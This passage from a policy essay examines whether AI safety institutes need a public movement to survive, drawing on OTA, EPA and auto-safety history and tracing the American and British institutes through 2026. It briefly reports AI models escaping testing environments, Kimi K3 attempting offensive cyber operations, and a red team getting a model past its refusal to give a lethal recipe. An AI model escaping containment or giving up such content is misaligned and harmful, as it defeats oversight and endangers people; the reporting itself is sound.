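An AI safety institute may still need defenders, because an agency can make enemies by publishing measurements as easily as by making demands. The US Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered some members of Congress by forecasting cotton prices they did not like, and it angered Southern conservatives by surveying a community in Mississippi. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' lobby, had consistently opposed the agency. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its work to two other agencies (Lewis 2002, *The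 Politics of Agency Termination*).

The second difference concerns who benefits. Women are an identifiable group of voters, and many know from experience what an equality office is for, even if feminists disagreed about subjects such as prostitution. AI safety benefits nearly everyone, but most people will never learn that a test prevented an accident, so each has little reason to write to a legislator about an institute's budget. This makes a movement harder to build, though people have organised to defend clean air, which has the same problem. It also makes a movement more necessary, since no existing group will defend the institute by default.

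Finally, an institute faces a few very rich companies that control the systems it studies. The closest parallel in the RNGS studies is job training, where unions and employers dominated policymaking and women's agencies did worst. The companies' power is a reason to want a movement outside government as a counterweight. But an institute that needs the companies' permission to test models could lose access if a movement angers them. This difference could therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a movement, depending on whether the institute has a legal right of access.

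Agencies that do technical work offer a better test of the objection than more reasoning about the differences.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. OTA is probably the nearest American precedent for an AI safety institute, since it was a small expert body that could advise but not regulate. In early 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to *On the Edge* (American Institute of Physics, 1995).

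OTA's founders designed it to be neutral. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw its work, and its reports had to set out several policy options instead of recommending one. Its studies could still influence legislation. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* credits an OTA report on lie detectors, which found no scientific support for using them in security screening of staff, with much of the impetus for a 1988 law restricting their use by employers. In 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), the project attributed this largely to OTA's efforts to avoid firm stands on policy.

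Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. By February, Congressional Quarterly reported that OTA had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill".

Most of OTA's defenders were legislators who knew its work. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led the effort to save it, and in June the House voted 220 to 204 to move its functions to the Library of Congress. In the Senate, the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens and four Democrats proposed $15 million to preserve those functions, but lost 54 to 45. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned that without significant public support the money could disappear from a much larger bill. A week after the Senate vote, House and Senate negotiators agreed to close OTA, and it shut at the end of September.

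Congress never repealed the 1972 act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's structure, duties and powers are all still in the law, but Congress stopped funding them. Writing an institute into law therefore cannot make a legislature fund it.

John Gibbons, who ran OTA for 14 years, offered an explanation in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995): "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Only the board and the leading members of committees could request studies, so most of the newly elected members had never dealt with OTA and saw no reason to keep it. This is evidence that technical credibility and supporters in both parties are not enough to protect an institute.

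A movement would not necessarily have saved OTA. Many Republicans still resented its reports from the 1980s, which doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence would work, and by then OTA had close ties to few politicians. In 1977 it had nearly failed because it was too close to one. Critics from both parties accused Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, of using OTA for his own purposes. The director resigned, and a new one, who stopped board members from placing their aides on the staff, restored its reputation. Leicht would presumably expect an alliance with a movement to cause similar trouble.

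Attempts to revive OTA have failed. The House voted against restarting it by 236 to 191 in 2017, and by 217 to 195 in 2018, when supporters were asking for only $2.5 million, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final law provided nothing. Congress turned instead to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, compared with the roughly 750 assessments and other papers OTA produced in a little over two decades. The Government Accountability Office opened a larger science office in 2019, 24 years after OTA closed.

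### The Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a regulator with thousands of staff, so it is less like an AI institute than OTA was. But its work also depends on measurement and benefits nearly everyone, and it had a movement behind it when a hostile government took office.

Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first head of the EPA, wanted the agency to manage with much less money and interfere less with industry. According to the EPA's own figures, its workforce fell by 17% between the 1980 and 1983 fiscal years, from 13,078 to 10,832, and its budget fell by 21%, from $4.7 billion to $3.7 billion. *EPA Under Siege* (2023), by EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor American environmental policy, gives the same figure for the budget cut but puts the staff cut at 26%. It also reports that regional offices referred 79% fewer civil cases to headquarters.

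EPA employees responded by leaking documents to reporters and sympathetic politicians. Current and former employees formed a "Save EPA" group and a union, and environmental and community groups joined the resistance. Congress began several investigations in 1982, and the Democratic-majority House found Gorsuch in contempt for withholding documents about Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Gorsuch and more than a dozen other political appointees resigned, according to Civil Beat's *Trump Administration Is on Track to Cut 1 in 3 EPA Staffers* (2025). Reagan then changed course, and by 1988 the EPA had 14,442 staff, more than before he took office.

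Environmental groups grew quickly during the attack. The Sierra Club, one of the largest, had 181,773 members in 1980. *Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle, 2021) reports that the club gained nearly 65,000 members in the year to 1981 and another 80,000 the next year. It also finds that the club's membership tended to grow under Republican presidents between 1960 and 2016, after allowing for changes in population, education and unemployment. So a movement that looks too small to protect an agency under a friendly government may grow once a hostile one attacks. However, the Sierra Club was almost 90 years old in 1981 and already knew how to recruit members. Much of the anger was also directed at targets other than the EPA. In 1981 the club and its allies collected more than a million signatures against James Watt, who ran the Interior Department.

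It is hard to say how much the movement contributed to Gorsuch's fall. EDGI attributes her fall largely to revelations of conflicts of interest and lying under oath, which came out through leaks, journalists and congressional subpoenas. Campaign groups can give politicians a reason to pursue a scandal, but they cannot issue subpoenas, and if the president's party had controlled the House, it might have ignored this scandal.

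The second Trump administration is a rough comparison. The environmental movement was larger than in 1981 (the Sierra Club reported more than 750,000 members in 2017), but the president's party now controlled both houses of Congress. The EPA's staff fell by about a quarter between January and September 2025, from 16,155 to 12,198, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite the stronger movement, this cut was larger and faster than the one the EPA's own figures show under Gorsuch.

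The EPA's budget held up much better. The White House asked Congress to cut it from $9.1 billion to $4.2 billion, but Congress approved $8.8 billion. Environmental campaigners may have helped, but legislators also had their own reasons to resist the cuts. According to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Budget Would See Deep Cuts Under Trump’s Spending Plan* (2025), the proposed cuts included $2.46 billion from drinking water and sewage funds that, the White House complained, Congress had "heavily earmarked" for particular projects. An AI safety institute does not fund local projects like these, so it would have to find legislators with some other reason to defend it.

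### Auto safety

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars and crash-tests them, exists because of a campaign. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of selling vehicles they knew to be dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress passed the law that led to the agency later that year. *The New Atlantis* traces the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the same wave of public scepticism about technology, but OTA never had a campaign of its own.

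Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Nader's, headed the agency under President Carter. She was about the closest equivalent to a femocrat in auto safety. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm sued the agency, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not properly justified the withdrawal. The government issued a new version of the requirement the following year.

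The campaign led to the agency's creation, but an insurer won the court case that saved the agency's best-known rule. Insurers had a financial interest in safer cars because they pay for injuries, and the 1966 law gave them grounds to sue. An AI institute would benefit from a similar ally, perhaps among the insurers or banks that would bear the cost of an AI failure, but that ally would also need a law to sue under. Crash testing also depends less on the industry's cooperation than AI testing does, because the agency can buy its cars from dealers.

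### How often agencies die

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened. David Lewis looked more broadly, at 426 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had been terminated by the end of that period. That is 59%, although his article gives 62%. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that agencies were rarely terminated, but he looked mainly at those that had already lasted for decades.

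Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it and all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. A change of name alone, which the American AI institute has been through twice, did not count. The definition is fairly broad, because some of an agency's staff and work could continue elsewhere after it was counted as terminated.

Lewis then estimated how various conditions changed an agency's risk of termination in a given year, assuming it had survived until then.

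| Condition | Risk of termination |
|---|---|
| The president is from a different party than when the agency was created | About 67% higher |
| The president's party also controls Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

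Three of these conditions applied to the American institute in 2025: the president was from the other party, that party also controlled Congress, and no statute had created the institute. Multiplying Lewis's estimates puts its risk at nearly seven times that of a statutory agency with a friendly president and a divided Congress. This is only an illustration, because Lewis left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies and small offices, and an AI institute resembles all three in some ways.

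The results suggest that a statute helps protect an agency but does not guarantee its survival, since OTA had one and is among the 251 terminated agencies. The results also fit the experience of women's agencies, which fared worst where a hostile government could act alone or had a majority. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which uses the same set of agencies, again found less risk of termination under divided government, and found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency begins work. The first AI safety institutes will reach that age in 2028.

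British agencies also suffer from political turnover. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the executive agencies that carried out much of the work of British ministries between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies their predecessors had created, especially when an agency attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be ended than those that met them.

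Good performance protected few agencies, which is a problem for the view that an institute can rely on good work, although meeting official targets is not the same as having a strong reputation. People who want a movement have to consider that publicity may make an institute a more tempting target for a new minister. But publicity and termination may also be linked because journalists write more about agencies that are already in trouble.

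None of these studies measured whether an agency had a movement behind it. Lewis assumes that the coalition that creates an agency will keep protecting it, but does not test how much difference a strong coalition makes. The studies are therefore much better evidence of the danger an institute faces than of how much a movement would help protect it.

### What is left of the analogy

The comparison between AI safety institutes and women's policy agencies holds when it comes to dependence on the government. OTA and the EPA did technical work, but they were still vulnerable to changes of government in much the same way as the women's agencies.

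The premise that agencies win policy gains mainly by working with a movement applies less well to AI safety institutes, because an institute does not need a movement to give it goals. The record of technical agencies better fits a narrower premise, that an agency keeps its money and powers under a hostile government mainly where an organised group outside government has a reason to defend it and a legislature or court that the government does not control can act. That group can be a movement, such as the environmentalists who defended the EPA in the early 1980s, or a business, such as an insurance company.

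## The American institute under two presidents

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, no statute protected the American institute, but it had an unusually long list of supporters, most of them companies.

### An appeal led by industry

The Biden administration had set up the institute on its own authority, so a later administration could change its name, duties and leadership without asking Congress. In 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, tried to get Congress to put the institute into law. More than 45 organisations, companies and universities joined their first letter, in July, according to Gastfriend (2024) in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. Their second letter, on 21 October, had 66 signatories and went to the leaders of both parties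 in both houses (ITI and ARI, 2024). House and Senate committees had each approved a bipartisan bill to authorise the institute, and the signatories wanted the two chambers to agree on a final version before that Congress ended.

Of the 66 signatories, 45 were companies, investors or trade associations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Four were universities or university centres, and the other 17 were think tanks, advocacy groups and other non-profits. The organisers' announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, describes some signatories as "leaders in the movement for AI safeguards". The list includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Policy and Encode Justice (the youth organisation that Leicht holds up as a model), but not PauseAI.

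The signatories appealed mainly to American leadership. They wrote that other countries were founding institutes and that the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules" if it did not lead through its own. They did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. This was close to the quiet, technical and bipartisan campaign that Leicht recommends, but Congress ended its session without passing either bill, even though the president was still friendly to the institute. The failure is only weak evidence against such campaigns, because the second letter came about ten weeks before the session ended. It is also hard to tell how much the companies cared, since signing a letter takes very little effort.

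### A new name and a new job

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. OpenAI had asked for a single "front door" to the federal government three months earlier, so the change gave at least one of the October signatories something it wanted. Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the focus had moved away from overall safety and that the centre would now "ensure US dominance" of AI standards.

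The institute's work changed less than its official mission. In July 2026 Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety, and two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it always had.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions and, where appropriate, publish the results. That September the institute published an evaluation that found shortcomings and risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published another on a newer DeepSeek model. These reports are weak evidence of independence, because the administration wanted them and the institute did not need DeepSeek's goodwill to test models that anyone can download.

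### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute. Accounts of what happened next differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still being hired. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic. If so, Burns lost the post partly because of a link to industry. Leicht had warned that a contentious ally can hurt an institute, and in this case the ally was Anthropic, one of the companies whose support was supposed to protect it.

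The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In May, the institute announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing those agreements from its website without explaining why.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, President Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's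 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The halt was not quite complete, because in July the institute and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited this assessment but complained that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The administration had asked for those findings a year before. The Kimi and DeepSeek reports all concerned Chinese companies, so they don't show whether the institute could embarrass an American one.

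Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, when the Commerce Department confirmed it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna referred to press reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too. Arvind Raman became acting head of the institute while remaining director of NIST, according to Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026).

On 4 August the White House went over a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not release it publicly (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Transformer had written in July that the institute would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing, but outsiders cannot check this while the framework is secret. The companies were now dealing directly with the White House, so they may have had less need for a point of contact at the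 Commerce Department. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked whether a company would still be liable for damage if the government had approved its model based on a false safety claim.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the president ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This presumably explains the institute's latest name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence". Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one does not seem to have changed the institute's role.

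The president also asked the companies to police themselves. In September Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties and no timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News.

On 4 October the president named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority, no budget and no place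 in the structure of government.

The Force has no statutory authority, so it cannot order a company to submit a model for testing or to delay a release. But its leaders have legal powers in their other jobs, so a company that refuses a request from the Force takes a risk. Ferguson's commission, for example, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over AI agents that had escaped from their testing environments.

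The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how it divided the work:

- Michael will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.
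- The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability".
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the September accord.

An AI safety institute could do most of this, but none of these three jobs went to the American one. The June order had already given the classified cyber tests to other agencies. In Bauer's terms this looks like arena shifting, since nobody abolished the institute but much of its natural work went elsewhere. Some of the moves are defensible, because the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a small office in the Commerce Department, and some findings would help attackers if published.

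In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Research on women's policy agencies gives both sides some support, because agencies near the centre of government tended to have more influence but were also more exposed when the government changed. The informality is also a problem, because if the White House never issues a written order, Congress and the courts have nothing to review.

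### The codification bill

The institute's most determined supporters were on the House Science Committee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The committee approved it unanimously a week later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would establish the institute in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032.

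Congress could still provide less than it authorised, or nothing, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. For 2026 it gave the institute up to $10 million. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. Even the full $20 million authorised would be a modest increase.

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which bar a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Brian Babin, chairman of the committee considering the bill, promised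 to work on getting the amount right before the bill went further.

Two amendments from Democrats passed. According to the House Science Committee Republicans' record, one adds research on explainability and interpretability, meaning the study of why a model does what it does. The other directs the institute to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Both subjects matter for keeping advanced AI under human control, so the bill would restore some of the safety mandate the institute lost in 2025.

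In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for three years, according to FedScoop. It would also make the institute something close to a regulator. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report accidents to the institute and undergo audits by organisations it licensed, with a penalty of $1 million for each violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

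But the draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, which most Democrats found too broad. Some in the industry objected to the audits, while a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the audits and reporting requirements as a separate bill. A package like the draft could deprive an institute of a movement's help, because campaigners who want to keep state laws have little reason to fight for a package that strengthens the institute but weakens those laws.

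A law based on the broader draft would secure the institute's existence and duties, but in 2026 the administration could still have replaced Burns and left the director's post vacant after Fall resigned. The draft took its text on the institute from an older bipartisan bill under which the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In South Korea, President Yoon left the gender ministry without a minister for more than a year, even though it was established by statute.

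The House does not appear to have voted on the codification bill since June. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses after winning the midterm elections.

### Who spoke up for the institute

Companies defended the institute most visibly in 2024. By August 2026 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. It may have had a practical reason. Transformer reported that the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model before approving it, with little involvement from the institute, and a company in that position might well prefer a tester with predictable procedures. But the companies could also talk to the White House themselves, and there is little sign that any of them risked its standing there to defend the institute.

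Legislators were more persistent. On 26 June, the day after Babin's committee voted for the bill, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials. He accepted that the NSA should assess national security risks, but asked the administration to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna wrote in August to ask why the administration had removed Burns and Fall, taken down the testing agreements and blocked the reports. He also warned that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet.

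By November the institute was still not publishing. Budd and Khanna could ask questions, but neither could easily make the administration answer. Budd belonged to the president's party, and Khanna was in the minority, which cannot normally issue subpoenas. By contrast, when the Reagan administration withheld documents about the Environmental Protection Agency, the House had a Democratic majority that could hold the agency's director in contempt.

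These defenders also valued the institute mostly for its part in the competition with China. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* defends it on the same grounds and as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. An institute that relies on such supporters has more reason to study Chinese models and hacking than to fund research into loss of control, although the amendments to Obernolte's bill show that some legislators want that research too.

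Think tanks argued for the institute. The Federation of American Scientists campaigned for more funding and a firmer legal basis, and one of its staff told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make these decisions. Campaign groups with a mass membership hardly appear in published accounts of what happened to the institute. They may have written letters that nobody reported, but nothing suggests that any official had to consider the consequences of angering them.

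### How the predictions fared

The institute still has staff and a budget under a president from the other party, which so far supports the view that it does not need a movement to survive. But it may have survived because the president had little to gain by closing it, since nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to act on its advice.

The institute's record on its safety mandate is mixed. Its official job moved towards standards, security and serving industry. People who think institutes need a movement behind them would expect this when ministers and companies decide what an institute is for. But the institute kept at least some of its safety experts and continued testing frontier models.

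The institute's lack of influence fits neither side's prediction well. People who want a movement expected its influence to fade once politicians lost interest in AI safety. In 2026 the White House became much more interested in the risks, but the institute still had little influence because more powerful officials wanted to make the decisions themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, had told Transformer in July that a frightening incident might create sudden interest in strengthening the institute. Alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control followed, and the president responded with a voluntary accord and a new task force. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in Congress, Representative Suhas Subramanyam did try to add language on containing AI systems to that bill.

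The view that influence follows technical reputation also fits the American case poorly. Transformer describes the institute's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, yet their evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's safety report on those models and OpenAI's on GPT 5.6 both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The difference could reflect a smaller budget at the American institute, or findings that it reported privately.

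Those who think a movement is unnecessary predicted that institutes would report unwelcome findings privately. This may be happening, but outsiders cannot tell. The other side predicted that such findings would stop appearing unless outsiders demanded them, but outsiders in Congress demanded them and did not get them. A demand may work only if the people making it can punish a refusal.

The claim that a movement does harm remains untested, because no mass movement supported the institute. The administration also relied on quiet methods, such as giving informal instructions and leaving the director's post empty, though no campaign had provoked it.

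The case comes close to testing the view that officials, legislators and companies can protect an institute. In late 2024 the American institute had support from most of the leading AI companies and from members of both parties. It then lost much of its official safety mandate and, later, its freedom to publish. A defender of Carpenter's theory could reply that its coalition was too narrow because it never won over the security agencies or the people around the president. That is reasonable, but few people would have called the coalition narrow at the time.

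This one case cannot show what would have protected the institute, because it had neither a statute nor a movement, and the president's party controlled Congress throughout. A statute might have preserved its safety duties in 2025. A movement might have made it politically harder to halt publication in 2026, or might have won the statute that 45 companies, investors and trade associations had failed to get passed. Of these three conditions, only control of Congress is certain to change in January 2027. If the new committees use subpoenas to get the institute's reports published while it still has neither a statute nor a movement, that would be evidence that an opposition majority can protect an institute's work without them.

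## The British institute and others through changes of government

The British institute is the best evidence that an AI safety institute can survive without a movement. It had no statute and no mass movement behind it, yet it kept its staff and funding through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026. It also still publishes its research, which the American institute had stopped doing by November 2026.

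If this counts as a success, it refutes the claim that institutes need a movement to succeed. But the British case is an easier test than the American one, because neither prime minister who inherited the institute seems to have wanted to get rid of it, and its most serious trouble came from a foreign government.

### From Sunak to Burnham

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started the taskforce that became the institute, with £100 million. Labour won the general election in July 2024 with a large majority. No statute protected the institute, so the new ministers could have closed it or merged it into another body. James and colleagues found that British ministers often closed or merged agencies their predecessors had created.

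Labour planned to strengthen the institute. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Keir Starmer's government intended to pass an AI bill that would have made it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. More than two years after Labour was elected, the institute's website still placed it inside a ministry. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also had no legal power to make a company share a model.

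Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Both are Labour, so this tested the institute less than the change of party had. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. In November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

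### What may have protected it

The early money probably helped. By the time Labour took office, the institute had been recruiting and testing models for months, so ministers inherited a working organisation instead of a plan. It is still well funded. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, its budget is about ten times the American institute's.

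Much of the money pays for people governments find hard to hire. In October Narayan said that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A New York Times profile, republished as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes a team led by Xander Davies, then 25, that simulates attacks on AI systems. When one model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

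Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. This fits Carpenter's theory that an agency gains protection by providing a service nobody else can. But Transformer ranked the American institute's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and that institute was still sidelined.

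The difference may be that British ministers need their institute more. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the White House can deal with them directly. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. Narayan told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that the institute's access to unreleased models covered almost every frontier model and gave Britain insight into their development. A minister who closed the institute would lose that access, whatever campaigners thought.

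The institute is also convenient for a government that wants to act on AI without yet regulating the companies. Narayan said in the same interview that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem useful.

The British institute had all these advantages at once, so its case cannot show which mattered most. It also cannot show how the institute would have fared under a prime minister who thought AI safety was a mistake.

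### What the renaming dropped

In February 2025 Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

That was only partly true. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to look at harms to society, such as AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces biases when transport or emergency services use it. The institute had invited applications for research grants on these subjects. Fortune concluded that the institute had stopped watching for risks to society and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control either.

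Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the renaming as part of a turn towards American priorities, and notes that Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. A British government that wanted to stay on good terms with the Trump administration had an obvious reason to drop the word "safety" and any work on bias.

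But the institute kept working on loss of control. AISI now lists "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. Some research on AI's effects on people also continued. In June 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when users ask. The test covered five languages, in both text and speech.

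The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's mandate without destroying it. The government dropped the subjects that were most awkward with Washington, which gives some support to the prediction that a mandate shrinks to what ministers and companies want when it has no movement behind it. AI Now objected to the institute's closer ties with the defence ministry, so outsiders did care about its direction, but they had no obvious way to punish the government for changing it. It is harder to explain this way why work on loss of control survived. Perhaps the staff cared about it, or ministers accepted that an AI system nobody can control is a security risk too.

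The focus on security also gave the institute supporters who would remain when the governing party changed, although they may care more about hacking than about loss of control.

### The loss of access in September 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed how easily it could interfere with the institute's voluntary arrangements. Starmer's office lobbied for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. But the institute was using Mythos 5 in its tests in July, so the block either did not cover the institute or had ended by then.

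In early September Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

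Anthropic's announcement had limited the model to a set of American organisations and said the company was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that, according to a senior official, the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official defended the order of testing on the grounds that "they're American companies".

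President Trump's broader reason was that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not publicly object. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to help slow AI development.

The timing mattered because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered these models. A test after release may still find a flaw that the company can fix, but it is too late to delay the launch.

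On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The usual figure of 17 days without access counts from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Anthropic's models the gap was at least 32 days, counting from 9 September, when Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1.

### What restored access

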